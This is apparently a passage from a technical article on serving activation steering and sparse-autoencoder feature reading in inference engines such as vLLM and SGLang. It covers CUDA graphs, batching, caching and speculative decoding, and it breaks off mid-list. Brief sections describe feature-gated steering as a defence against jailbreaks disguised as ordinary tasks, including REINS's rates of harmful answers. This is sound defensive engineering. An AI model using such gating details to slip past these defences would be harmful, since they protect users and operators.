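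Research code usually edits activations with a PyTorch hook. When the engine records a graph, Python calls each layer, so the hook runs once and its kernels become part of the graph. When the engine replays the graph, those kernels run again, but Python doesn't call the layers, so the hook itself doesn't run. Some hooks therefore keep working, while others fail or give wrong results without raising an error.

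| What the hook does | Result with a CUDA graph | Version that works |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed vector | The graph repeats the addition on every step | No change needed |
| Multiplies the vector by a Python variable | The strength stays at the value it had during recording | Keep the strength in GPU memory and overwrite it between steps |
| Uses a Python "if" to edit only when a latent is above a threshold | Recording fails, because the CPU has to wait for a result from the GPU | Compute a 0 or 1 on the GPU and multiply the edit by it |
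| Appends each activation to a Python list | The list receives entries only during recording | Copy activations to a fixed GPU buffer and collect them after the step |

Clamping a latent requires no decisions in Python, because the encoder row, the ReLU and the change along the decoder column are all GPU arithmetic. Even the conditional Refusal Clamp of Khoriaty and colleagues could run inside a graph if its ten threshold tests were written as multiplications by 0 or 1. Research code for these edits often breaks the graph only because the person who wrote it had no reason to avoid Python.

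The easiest way to make any hook work is to turn CUDA graphs off. vLLM has a setting for this, which its developers recommend for debugging. But every request on the server then runs eagerly, including those that don't use steering.

### Pausing the graph for Python

An engine can also stop the graph, run some Python and start another graph. vLLM already does something similar by default when a step includes prefill. It records the model in pieces and runs attention eagerly between them, whereas a step with only decoding uses one full graph. These breaks don't help a hook on a whole layer, because the pieces still cover everything except attention.

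SGLang lets developers choose where to pause a CUDA graph by marking a function. When the engine reaches that function during recording, it ends the current graph, runs the function eagerly and begins a new graph. On each replay, the function runs eagerly again, and SGLang copies its result to the memory address that the next graph reads from. SGLang's *Breakable CUDA Graph* says each pause adds one graph launch and one Python call, and describes the overhead as negligible if there are only a few pauses.

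LMSYS's prefill measurements give a rough estimate of the slowdown from pausing a graph. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, a full graph was 1.93 times as fast as eager execution and a breakable graph 1.70 times as fast. The breakable graph, which paused for attention in each of the model's 36 layers, took about 13% longer than the full graph, or about 0.4% per pause. A single pause for a steering edit should therefore slow the model by well under 1%, plus the time the Python code takes to run. Pausing at every layer would slow it much more.

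These were single requests with one output token each, so results for decode could differ. SGLang uses full graphs for decode by default, and marked functions have no effect there unless the operator selects the breakable graph type. Without that setting, an edit could work on the prompt but behave differently while the model generates its answer.

### Finding the right rows

A hook that runs at the right moment can still edit the wrong tokens. In research code, a hook usually receives an array with separate dimensions for requests and positions, but an inference engine joins the tokens from all requests along one dimension. Suppose requests A and B are each generating a token while the engine processes five tokens of C's prompt. The hook receives an array of seven rows, with row 0 for A, row 1 for B and rows 2 to 6 for C. If it adds a vector to the whole array, it steers all three requests.

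To steer only C, the hook needs the order of the requests and the boundaries between them (0, 1, 2 and 7). Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a vLLM plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, reads both from the information vLLM keeps about each step, then edits only the slice belonging to the request being steered.

If the engine splits prompts into chunks, steering code must also convert a token's position in the prompt to a row in the current chunk. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, position 3,000 (counting from zero) is at row 952 of that request's second chunk. Code that edits only the last token of a prompt has to check whether the current chunk is the final one. Goodfire also found that SGLang's field for sequence lengths means different things in prefill and decode. Goodfire was only collecting activations, so it could sort its rows after the forward pass, but steering code must identify the right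 rows before the next layer starts.

### Where to add the vector on several GPUs

If code adds the steering vector to each GPU's partial output on an eight-GPU server, the merged result contains the vector eight times, so the steering is eight times as strong as intended. Adding the vector after the merge avoids this.

All eight GPUs must then make the same edit. If only one did, the next layer would combine results from steered and unsteered copies of the activation. Reading requires only one copy, because they are all identical. vLLM-lens steers on every GPU but captures activations on only one.

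Inference engines often combine several operations into one kernel, so some intermediate activations never reach GPU memory. Editing one of these activations requires splitting the kernel, which slows the model. In the current version of ORIGAMI, Blum and colleagues' system for running interpretability code in vLLM, the kernel stays split even after the operator switches the edit off.

### How much slower the research libraries are

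Blum and colleagues compared ORIGAMI with NNsight and TransformerLens, two popular research libraries for reading and changing activations, and with EasySteer, a steering framework built on vLLM. They steered Llama 3.1 8B on two A100s under full load and compared each system with vLLM without steering.

| System | How the edit runs | Increase in mean inter-token latency |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | Inside the CUDA graph | 1.2% for one layer |
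| EasySteer, graph mode | Inside the CUDA graph | Similar to ORIGAMI |
| EasySteer, split mode | In Python between graphs | Up to 68% |
| NNsight | Eagerly | 154% for one layer |
| TransformerLens | Eagerly | 443% for one layer |

The edits were simple steering operations, so these figures don't include the computation a full SAE would add. That computation would make little difference for NNsight and TransformerLens, since an SAE that only read features from one layer of a model increased latency by at most 9.1% on the same two GPUs.

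Throughput fell by more than the added latency alone would explain. If a server keeps the same number of requests running, a 154% increase in time per token cuts throughput by 61%, and a 443% increase cuts it by 82%. Across all their tests of reading and steering, Blum and colleagues measured throughput losses of 85% to 99.8% for the two libraries. The additional loss presumably came from running fewer requests at once. An operator who looked only at latency would badly underestimate how many more GPUs these libraries need.

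The TransformerLens figures are less certain than the others because Blum and colleagues ran TransformerLens only once. Its time to first token was 98% lower than vLLM's, but they warn against comparing that number with the other systems' results.

EasySteer's split mode reduced throughput by up to 39%. This agrees with the latency figure, because steps that take 68% longer would cut throughput by about 40%. The loss is far larger than SGLang's estimate for a few pauses. EasySteer may pause at more layers or do more work in Python at each pause, but the published results don't separate these causes. Its graph mode avoids the slowdown for simple edits with one vector, but isn't available for probes or for steering that depends on the activation.

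### Compiling the edit into the graph

ORIGAMI generates the code for an edit before vLLM records its graphs, so no Python has to run during replay. A developer specifies whether to read or change an activation, at which layers, at which point within each layer, and under what condition. One of the test applications, for example, compares the activation at layer 12 with a direction that indicates a request the model should refuse. If they are similar enough, it adds a refusal vector at a range of later layers starting at layer 15. ORIGAMI handles this as follows:

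1. The compiler translates the description into calls to GPU kernels and inserts them into vLLM's code for the model. It rejects an edit whose condition comes at the same layer as the change or later.
2. Each edit gets its own fixed area of GPU memory. The kernel at layer 12 writes a yes or no for every token there, and the later kernels read it. The CPU doesn't need to see the result.
3. vLLM records its graphs as usual, with the new kernels included.
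4. Before each step, the engine updates a small table in GPU memory that tells the kernels which requests to edit. The table stays at the same address, so the graph doesn't change.

If the table excludes a request, the edit's kernel still launches but skips that request's rows. An operator can also switch an edit off for the whole server, as with an idle SAE, and the GPU then doesn't launch the kernel.

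Switching takes microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM without the edit took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B. Recording graphs took about 70% of that time. During a restart, the server can't respond to any requests, and requests in progress lose their KV caches.

Blum and colleagues tested whether idle edits slow the model by loading six applications into one server and switching one off every 200 seconds. Throughput rose from 6,815 to 7,435 tokens per second and by the end matched that of unmodified vLLM. An operator can therefore load several edits in advance without losing speed while they are off, although large dictionaries would still take up memory unless the engine returned it to the KV cache.

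Active edits also reduced throughput only slightly, by an average of 1.84% across four models and nine applications that didn't use SAEs. Applications that covered every layer lost the most. Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some edits, which the team traced to a change in how its data lined up in memory, so differences of a fraction of a per cent mean little.

Clamping an SAE latent would fit this design, though a developer might have to write the kernel. The library has 15 kernels and accepts new ones, but it doesn't check that a custom kernel is safe to use in a CUDA graph. ORIGAMI also doesn't stop one application from interfering with another's memory. Blum and colleagues say a production system would need both safeguards. Someone also has to mark the insertion points by hand for each new model architecture.

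### EasySteer's speed depends on the comparison

EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) wraps a model's layers as vLLM loads them, so the same code supports many architectures. It can download SAE features from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, and use them as steering vectors.

In its main result, EasySteer ran 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as two earlier steering frameworks, pyreft and repeng, which both use Hugging Face's Transformers library. The test applied steering to all 28 layers of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on an A6000 GPU, using batches of long answers. EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng.

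Most of this advantage comes from batching. With one request at a time, EasySteer produced 56.8 tokens per second, compared with 34.7 for repeng and 27.9 for pyreft, making it 1.6 to 2 times as fast. The gap widens on a busy server because vLLM batches requests continuously, while the other frameworks ran fixed batches of 64 or 256 requests.

The comparison with plain vLLM is more useful to an operator who already runs an efficient engine. Xu and colleagues made this comparison for answers of up to 128 and up to 2,048 tokens.

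| Steering | Throughput loss, short answers | Throughput loss, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| One vector at one layer | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| One vector at all 28 layers | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all 28 layers | 18.9% | 9.4% |

Steering one layer slowed the short answers almost as much as steering all 28, so most of the slowdown must come from something EasySteer does once per step, such as working out which tokens to edit. The vectors contained only zeros, to keep the output the same length, but adding zeros takes as long as adding any other numbers.

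These losses are much smaller than those Blum and colleagues found when they ran EasySteer in eager mode. On four steering applications with Llama 3.1 8B, inter-token latency rose by 148% to 510% and throughput fell by 56% to 82%. The choice of baseline probably explains much of the difference. Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer with vLLM using CUDA graphs, whereas Xu and colleagues' baseline was probably running in eager mode too. In their test, plain vLLM took 14.7 milliseconds per token for a single request, though an A6000 can fetch that model's weights in under 5 milliseconds. If the baseline was in eager mode, their comparison leaves out the slowdown from running without CUDA graphs.

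To interpret a claim about steering overhead, operators need to know whether the unsteered baseline used CUDA graphs. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a 5% loss is small because the edit is efficient or because the baseline server was already slow.

### vLLM Hook

IBM's open-source plug-in, vLLM Hook, takes an approach similar to ORIGAMI's. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version, also called vLLM Hook MIA, which was released on 4 November 2026 and preserves CUDA graphs by default. It can capture activations, capture the data that attention uses, or steer the model. PyTorch hooks are still available, but only in eager execution.

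When capturing data for attention analysis, the plug-in allocates a fixed buffer for each layer before vLLM records its graphs. It then wraps the functions that prepare and run each step so it can direct the captured data to the right place and collect it afterwards. A configuration file specifies the steering vector, layers, method and strength, and individual requests can override these settings.

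Ko and colleagues describe the decoding overhead as small but give no percentage. Their design avoids the main cause of the slowdown in NNsight and TransformerLens, so the overhead for simple vectors could plausibly be close to ORIGAMI's. They also warn that editing too many activations or running heavy computations can slow the engine considerably. Running a full SAE is a heavy computation, and recording it in a graph removes only the launch delays.

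### vLLM-Lens and newer versions of NNsight

The UK AI Security Institute designed vLLM-Lens mainly for research on models too large for ordinary interpretability tools. It can split a model across several machines, and its developers have used it to run three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model.

The vLLM-Lens developers tested its speed by collecting activations from one layer of OPT-30B, an older Meta model, for 1,000 prompts. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, but 8.1 times as fast as Transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers tuned and tested their tool on the same cluster, which could favour it.

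The 20% figure applies to reading activations, and steering might be faster or slower. vLLM-Lens has to move every captured activation to CPU memory and compress it, which a steering edit doesn't require. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) presents a library with a lower overhead, below 7%, that stages the data in GPU and CPU buffers and exports it separately from the forward pass.

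In the institute's test, NNsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM was 10.6 times slower than vLLM-Lens. A later development version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. The 154% increase that Blum and colleagues measured may therefore be out of date for current versions of NNsight, but it is still a fair estimate of what can happen when a library runs the model eagerly.

### Goodfire's version of SGLang

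Goodfire built steering for Kimi K2 Thinking on top of its SGLang code for collecting activations. The collection system separates the forward pass from the slower work of saving data:

1. The GPU copies each activation to a preallocated buffer in its own memory, which takes very little time, and continues with the model.
2. A thread on the CPU waits until that copy is complete, then transfers the activation to CPU memory.
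3. Another thread separates the mixed batch into individual documents, labels every token, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens, which take up about 33 TB after compression, or about 11 KB per token. At 14,000 tokens per second, the system saved about 150 MB per second, a tiny fraction of what a link between a GPU and a CPU can carry. Collecting the activations on ten servers would take about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would take close to a week on the same hardware.

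We can infer little about steering from this speed, because Goodfire collected all the activations in prefill and chose not to support CUDA graphs. Adjusting a feature while the model is reasoning requires an edit during decode, where launch delays matter most. Goodfire demonstrated this on Kimi K2 Thinking's chain of thought, but it hasn't published the overhead or said whether the steering code supports CUDA graphs.

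### Built-in support in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM has gained a built-in way to read activations but still appears to lack one for steering. A change by Schmitt-Ulms (2026), which the project merged on 2 March 2026, saves hidden states to disk. Its author warned that the implementation was inefficient for long prompts, because it rewrites everything saved so far after each chunk. IBM's *vLLM.hook* project page adds that the built-in method has to load a drafter, a small model meant for speeding up generation, and so leaves less memory for the KV cache.

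In November 2026, Ko and colleagues wrote that vLLM did not support reading or modifying important internal states. That claim is too strong for reading, given Schmitt-Ulms's change, but operators still need a plug-in or a modified engine to steer.

SGLang offers more general ways to insert code, although none is a dedicated steering feature. SGLang's *Model Hooks*, documentation written for a proposed change to the engine, describes hooks that an operator lists in the server's startup settings. A hook can return a changed activation, so it could add a steering vector. SGLang attaches hooks once at startup, runs them on every forward pass and provides no way to remove them. In a full decode graph, the addition would replay correctly, but as with any other Python code, changing a Python variable later would have no effect.

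SGLang also supports plug-ins that can run code before or after any function, or replace whole classes. A developer could use one to install a GPU kernel before the engine records its graphs, without maintaining a separate copy of SGLang. The developer would still have to handle request boundaries, multiple GPUs and changes to the steering strength.

At least one commercial engine has built-in steering. Aleph Alpha's *Enable user-defined steering for a checkpoint* suggests a strength of 0.062 for Llama 3.1 8B. The operator has to set this in the configuration of the worker that runs the model, and restart the worker to change it. That could be acceptable for a company that steers every answer in the same way, but it would be much less practical for a service that lets customers adjust features during a conversation.

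## Different steering settings for different users on one server

A service that lets customers adjust features has to apply each customer's edits only to that customer's tokens, even when several customers share a batch. Finding the right tokens adds very little time or memory to each step. Prefix caching is a bigger problem, because customers with different settings can't fully share a prompt's KV cache if their edits change the cached values.

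### Matching edits to tokens

In the earlier batch of seven rows, requests A and B have one row each and C has five. vLLM-Lens edits each request's slice of rows from Python, so each request can use its own steering vector. However, the slices change at every step, so this method is poorly suited to CUDA graphs, which replay a fixed sequence of operations.

ORIGAMI avoids this problem with the small table it updates before each step. The table is a bitmask with one bit for each pair of request and application, so 64 requests and six applications need only 48 bytes. However, a bit can only turn an edit on or off, so if 100 users each choose their own mix of features, the server also needs a record of which vector to add for each user.

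A table of steering vectors in GPU memory would solve this. ORIGAMI doesn't include one, but the design needs only operations that a CUDA graph can record:

1. When a user changes their settings, the server multiplies each chosen decoder column by its strength, adds the results and writes the sum to a free row of the table. Row 0 always contains zeros.
2. Before each step, the engine writes a row number for every token in the batch. If A uses row 3, B has no steering and C uses row 7, the list is 3, 0, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7.
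3. At the steered layer, one kernel looks up each token's row and adds it to the activation.

The table and the list keep the same sizes and memory addresses, so the engine can replay the graph even when their contents change. For Llama 3.3 70B, each row takes 16 KB at 16-bit precision. A table for 1,000 users takes 16 MB, as much as the KV cache for 50 tokens.

Clamping needs more memory because the kernel has to read an encoder row, a decoder column and a target value for each latent. It also needs a fixed maximum number of latents per user. With a limit of eight, each user's settings take up about 262 KB, so 1,000 users with no features in common need about 262 MB.

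### Comparison with LoRA adapters

Serving systems already solve a similar problem for LoRA adapters, which are small weight updates that customise a model for one customer or task. An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension r is the adapter's rank. Blum and colleagues cite Punica and S-LoRA, two systems that keep one base model and select an adapter for each request.

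Steering vectors are much smaller than adapters. *On representation steering* estimates that a rank-r adapter on the activations of one layer takes 2r times as much memory as a vector, or 16 times at rank 8. Many adapters cover every weight matrix in every layer. At rank 8, such an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 21 million weights, 5,120 times as many as one steering vector. At 16 bits per weight, a hundred of these adapters take 4.2 GB, while a hundred vectors take 0.8 MB.

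Adapters are also simpler to serve because they differ only in their numerical values, so one kernel can handle them all. Blum and colleagues point out that interpretability applications also differ in what they do, when they act and where in the model they run. The table above works only if every user has the same kind of edit at the same layer. A service could impose that rule and still let users choose any feature in the dictionary.

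### Why steering conflicts with prefix caching

A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. An engine can therefore reuse them only if the entire preceding sequence matches, as *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) explains. With steering, the settings also have to match.

Let x_l be a token's residual stream after layer l. Layer l computes the token's key and value from x_(l−1), the vector it receives. An edit after layer L changes x_L, which has two consequences:

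- Layers 1 to L have already computed their keys and values, so those entries stay valid under any setting.
- Layer L + 1 receives the edited vector, so its keys and values change. In later layers, even unedited tokens can change if they attend to edited ones.

Tokens before the first edited token keep valid entries in every layer, because a token never attends to later ones.

With Goodfire's dictionaries, an edit leaves about 63% of the prompt's cache valid in Llama 3.3 70B (50 of 80 layers) and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B (19 of 32). Editing the 70B model at layer 33, as McKenzie and colleagues chose to do, would leave 41% valid. An ordinary LoRA adapter that changes the key and value matrices in every layer leaves none of it valid.

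### A system prompt shared by 100 users

Suppose 100 users of Llama 3.3 70B share a 4,000-token system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. One copy of the prompt's KV cache takes up 1.31 GB. Computing it during prefill takes at least 1.8 GPU-seconds on A100s, not counting attention. The table compares the options when each user has a different steering setting.

| Arrangement | KV cache for the system prompt | Minimum prefill time |
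|---|---|---|
| Steer every token, share nothing | 131 GB | 181 GPU-seconds |
| Steer every token, share layers 1 to 50 | 50 GB | 69 GPU-seconds |
| Steer only tokens after the system prompt | 1.3 GB | 1.8 GPU-seconds |

In the ORIGAMI test on four GPUs, the cache held about 480,000 tokens with the SAEs' memory returned to it. If 100 users each had a separate copy of this 4,000-token prompt, the copies would fill 400,000 tokens and leave each user about 800 for a conversation. If the users shared one copy, each would have about 4,760.

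The same problem occurs on smaller GPUs. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026) calculates that an L4 running Llama 3.1 8B can hold 139 requests of 4,096 tokens each if they share 90% of their tokens, but only 15 if they share none. Real prompts can also be much longer than 4,000 tokens. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* found average lengths of 18,700 and 32,000 tokens in request logs from two organisations.

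Sharing only the first 50 layers would require changes to the engine. In vLLM, a cache block spans all layers, so the engine would need separate blocks for the lower and upper layers. It would also have to save the prompt's residual stream after layer 50, which takes 66 MB. Otherwise it would have to rerun the first 50 layers for each user to get the input for layer 51, and sharing would save memory but almost no computation.

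An operator can avoid much of this overhead without changing the engine. Each distinct setting needs only one cached copy, so 100 users choosing from five presets need five copies, or 6.6 GB. Rounding strengths to a few levels also helps, since 0.50 and 0.51 would otherwise need separate caches. Starting the edit at the user's message would let all settings share the entire cached system prompt, though the steering might be weaker.

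### Keeping incompatible entries apart

If an engine's caching doesn't account for steering, it can reuse one user's steered cache for another user. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the engine identifies cached blocks by their tokens alone, regardless of which customer sent them. Suppose one user steers towards pirate talk, and then another sends the same system prompt without steering. The second user's request would reuse keys and values that contain the pirate edit, and the engine would report no error.

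vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes a way to prevent this. vLLM computes a hash for each full block from the previous block's hash, the block's tokens and any extra values that distinguish it. These extra values already include adapter IDs and image hashes. A request can also supply a "cache salt", which vLLM adds to the first block's hash. Every later hash depends on the first, so requests with different salts never share a block.

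A service that steers the whole prompt could use the steering setting as the cache salt. The salt should include the layer, features, strengths and type of edit, since changing any of these can change the cache. Users with identical settings would still share cache entries. For customers who need their caches kept private, the salt could also include a customer ID.

Blum and colleagues acknowledge that ORIGAMI doesn't yet support different applications on requests that share a prefix cache. It therefore can't handle the example of 100 users unless the operator prevents them from sharing cache entries. ORIGAMI runs inside vLLM, so vLLM's cache salts might be enough to prevent sharing, but Blum and colleagues don't report testing this. Without sharing, each steering setting would need its own copy of the prompt's cache.

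### Steering only the generated tokens

Output-only steering leaves the prompt unedited and starts with the first token the model generates. This keeps the prompt's cache shareable, but it isn't equivalent to steering every token, because the unedited prompt entries can pull the model back towards its usual behaviour.

Steering only generated tokens seems to need separate strength calibration from steering all tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a maximum strength of 3 when steering all tokens, but 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama when steering only generated tokens. These limits don't show that the edits had equal effects. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, treat the choice of tokens as a setting to tune for Llama 3.3 70B, along with the layer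 and strength.

Evidence from fine-tuned models suggests that some behaviours depend heavily on the prompt's cache. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) trained LoRA adapters for 12 tasks on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, then ran each fine-tuned model on a prompt cache from the original model. Habits such as always replying in German mostly disappeared, whereas skills such as extracting structured data usually survived. This is only indirect evidence about steering, because the adapters had learned to work with their own cache. Higher learning rates also made the fine-tuned models less dependent on their own cache.

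Editing only the last few prompt tokens may be enough. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for particular token positions and scored the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed a concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

| Tokens edited | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and generated tokens | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
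| Last two prompt tokens | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Editing the first two and last two tokens together gave the best scores, but changing the first two would prevent users with different settings from sharing the rest of the prompt's cache above the steered layer. Editing only the last two would keep almost all of the cache shareable and add no work during decode. The prompts in this test averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so the edit might be weaker after a 4,000-token system prompt. Bao and colleagues also found that vectors designed to steer every token don't convert easily to steering only the prompt, so an SAE's decoder column might not work well for this either.

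Another option is to edit the cache directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values once after prefill, and generation then runs normally. If the edit affects only the last prompt token, each user needs a private copy of just the final 16-token block, about 5 MB for Llama 3.3 70B. The method induced different reasoning styles, but worked better for some than others.

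Output-only steering still needs separate cache entries for the answers. vLLM also caches full blocks of generated tokens, and these blocks contain the effects of steering. If another user later sends the same conversation with a different steering setting, the engine could reuse those blocks. A cache salt would prevent this, but it would also change the first block's hash, so users could no longer share the cached system prompt. It would be better to add the steering setting only to the hashes of blocks that contain steered tokens.

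The server also has to track which tokens the model generated. When vLLM recomputes a request's cache after dropping it, it processes the earlier answer tokens in prefill. Code that steers only in decode steps would skip those tokens, which could change the rest of the answer. The same can happen in the next turn of a conversation if the engine has discarded the previous answer's cache. Steering by token position avoids both problems.

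### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the large model accepts most of them, it produces several tokens in little more time than it normally takes for one. Steering only the large model can make its predictions differ more often from the draft model's, so it rejects more of the proposed tokens.

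*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) gives the probability of accepting a token under the usual sampling method as 1 − TV(p, q), where p and q are the large and draft models' probabilities and TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. This equals the sum, over all possible tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities.

| Next token | Draft model | Large model, unsteered | Large model, steered |
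|---|---|---|---|
| "galaxy" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "ship" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "stars" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of acceptance | | 90% | 60% |

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate that doesn't vary by position, one pass of the large model produces an average of 4.1 tokens without steering and 2.3 with it. The steered output is still correct, because the large model replaces the tokens it rejects, but steering removes much of the speedup from drafting. The loss may shrink once the answer contains some pirate talk, since the draft model also takes those words as input and may begin to produce similar ones.

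Fine-tuning the large model causes a similar mismatch. In *Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding* (2024), a small LLaMA draft model had an acceptance rate of 0.76 with LLaMA-13B, but only 0.49 with Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026) also found a substantial drop after fine-tuning and adapted the draft model to recover some of the lost speed. Adapting a draft model to every user's steering setting would be impractical.

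The only direct evidence on steering is one practitioner's test in *Autoresearch*, where acceptance rose from 81.4% to 87.1% on structured output and fell from 26.1% to 24.4% on prose. Steering therefore doesn't always cause a large slowdown, but edits that change the wording of every sentence could cause one.

Steering the draft model as well might help. Its residual stream usually has fewer dimensions than the large model's, so the large model's SAE direction can't be added to it directly. *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding* (2025) computes a vector from the large model's activations at three depths and uses it to adjust the draft model. The method was designed for decoding without user edits, but activations from above the steered layer would carry information about the edit. A simpler precaution is to track the acceptance rate for each steering setting and turn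 off drafting where it no longer saves time.

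## Reading features from live traffic and steering only when they fire

To show users which features are active, raise an alarm or steer only in certain situations, an operator has to read features while the model runs. Adding a fixed direction doesn't require this. The extra computation depends mainly on whether the operator knows in advance which features matter, and on how often a reading triggers a step that needs more computation.

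### Showing the top features and watching known ones

To show a user the ten most active features, the server has to compute every latent, because any of them might be in the top ten. With Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, this takes 537 million multiply-adds per token and 1.07 GB of GPU memory for the encoder at 16 bits. Watching 50 features chosen beforehand requires only their encoder rows, which take about 410,000 multiply-adds per token and 0.8 MB. This doesn't work with TopK autoencoders, which need every latent's value to decide which ones fire. The same limit applies to edits to single latents.

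A service that needs the full encoder can still keep it off the main server by saving each conversation and running the text through a second copy of the model. This copy needs only prefill and can stop at layer 50 of 80. Users then see the features a moment after the answer. If the service steers at an earlier layer, the second copy has to apply the same edits, or its features will differ from those active during the answer.

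### What leaves the GPU

An index into 65,536 latents fits in two bytes, and a latent's 16-bit value takes two more. The table shows how much data the 70B dictionary produces for one token and for a prefill chunk of 8,192 tokens.

| Data sent to the CPU | One token | Prefill chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one watched feature | 2 bytes | 16 KB |
| Ten most active features | 40 bytes | 0.3 MB |
| All 121 active latents | 484 bytes | 4 MB |
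| Residual-stream activation | 16 KB | 134 MB |
| All latent values, including zeros | 131 KB | 1.07 GB |

The server should therefore select the active latents on the GPU and send only those. Blum and colleagues keep the results on the GPU until the end of each step, when the engine already exchanges scheduling data with the CPU, and then copy them to the CPU without making the GPU wait. They estimate that typical outputs, such as feature indices or probe scores, take a few bytes per request.

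Sending full activations is more likely to slow inference. At 25 GB per second, copying 134 MB takes about 5 milliseconds, and copying every latent value for the chunk takes 43 milliseconds. If the next operation has to wait for the copy, every prefill chunk takes that much longer. Goodfire avoided this wait with Kimi K2 Thinking by transferring data in the background.

### When a condition saves time

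Conditional steering reads a feature, compares it with a threshold and edits the activation if the value is high enough. Goodfire promoted it as a defence against jailbreaks in Ember, its hosted service. If R is the time spent reading per request, E the time an edit takes and f the share of requests that trigger it, the expected time per request is

R + fE

For a simple edit that adds one direction, checking whether the feature fires takes longer than always steering, because reading one latent takes as many multiply-adds as adding the direction. Blum and colleagues also launch the edit's kernel whether or not the condition holds. People usually add a condition to a simple edit to leave other requests unchanged.

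Applying an edit only when a condition is met can save a lot of time if the edit is slow. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a slow edit that makes a model refuse harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. For each prompt, the method first generates an unsteered answer and takes up to the first 32 tokens. It then uses gradients to find the SAE features that supported this text, and generates the real answer with those features set to zero and refusal features added. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the model, which engines such as vLLM don't normally run.

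A gate controls which prompts get this treatment. It averages each feature over the prompt's tokens, compares the result with a pattern of 256 features that distinguish harmful prompts, and opens if the two are similar enough. On Qwen3.5-4B, the gate opened for 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. The gate then opens for

f = 0.001 × 0.993 + 0.999 × 0.035 = 3.6%

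of requests. The table assumes that reading takes 2 milliseconds per request. The expensive edit takes 1,000 milliseconds, of which 800 go on 32 trial tokens at 25 milliseconds each and the rest on the gradients. The simple edit takes 1 millisecond.

| Gate | Requests edited | Average time, expensive edit | Average time, simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 ms | 1 ms |
| 3.5% false alarms | 3.6% | 38 ms | 2.04 ms |
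| 0.1% false alarms | 0.2% | 4 ms | 2 ms |
| No false alarms | 0.1% | 3 ms | 2 ms |

Harmful requests are so rare here that, with a 3.5% false-alarm rate, about 35 of every 36 edits go to harmless requests. Halving the false alarms would almost halve the average time, while catching the remaining 0.7% of harmful prompts would barely change it.

False alarms also make answers worse. Without the gate, the edit changed 26.4% of the model's answers to general multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell from 50.0% to 45.4%. With the gate, the edit changed 0.1% of answers and accuracy was 49.9%. The gate hardly weakened the defence against the disguised prompts. The model gave harmful answers to 90.3% of them without steering, 26.3% with steering on every prompt and 26.7% with the gate.

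The harmless prompts in the gate test included some that Ding and colleagues wrote to resemble the harmful ones. These probably caused most of the false alarms, since so few answers to general questions changed. The false alarm rate might therefore be below 3.5% for a general chatbot and much higher for a service used by security professionals.

The gate may also take more computation than reading 256 features. Its similarity score is a cosine, which divides by the length of the whole feature vector, covering every latent at every layer. Computing the cosine exactly requires running all 32 encoders, which takes about 1.7 billion multiply-adds per token, or more than 40% of the model's own arithmetic. Measuring the length over only the 256 chosen features would take about 0.7 million multiply-adds per token, but the operator would have to choose a new threshold.

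A token-level condition is more likely to fire by mistake at least once on a longer text. If each token has a false-alarm probability a, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. When a is 0.01%, this is 3% for 300 tokens and 63% for 10,000. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real increase would be slower, but an operator still shouldn't set a threshold using only short prompts.

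### Dr. No

*Dr. No*, published in November 2026, steers models to abstain when a question can't be answered from the image or text provided. It reads the gate for steering only once per prompt. Most of the experiments use LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a vision-language model, with an existing TopK dictionary of 32,768 latents per layer.

To find features for steering, the researchers built 25,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 20,000 were unanswerable. They kept the questions the model handled correctly and compared its latents at the last token of the prompt. They chose three latents that were more active when the model abstained and three that were more active when it answered. The steering vector v is the sum of the three abstention directions minus the sum of the three answering directions, with each direction scaled to unit length.

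At inference, the method works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt up to the chosen layer, which is 16 or 24 depending on the benchmark.
2. The SAE encodes the last prompt token, and the software averages the three abstention latents to get a value u.
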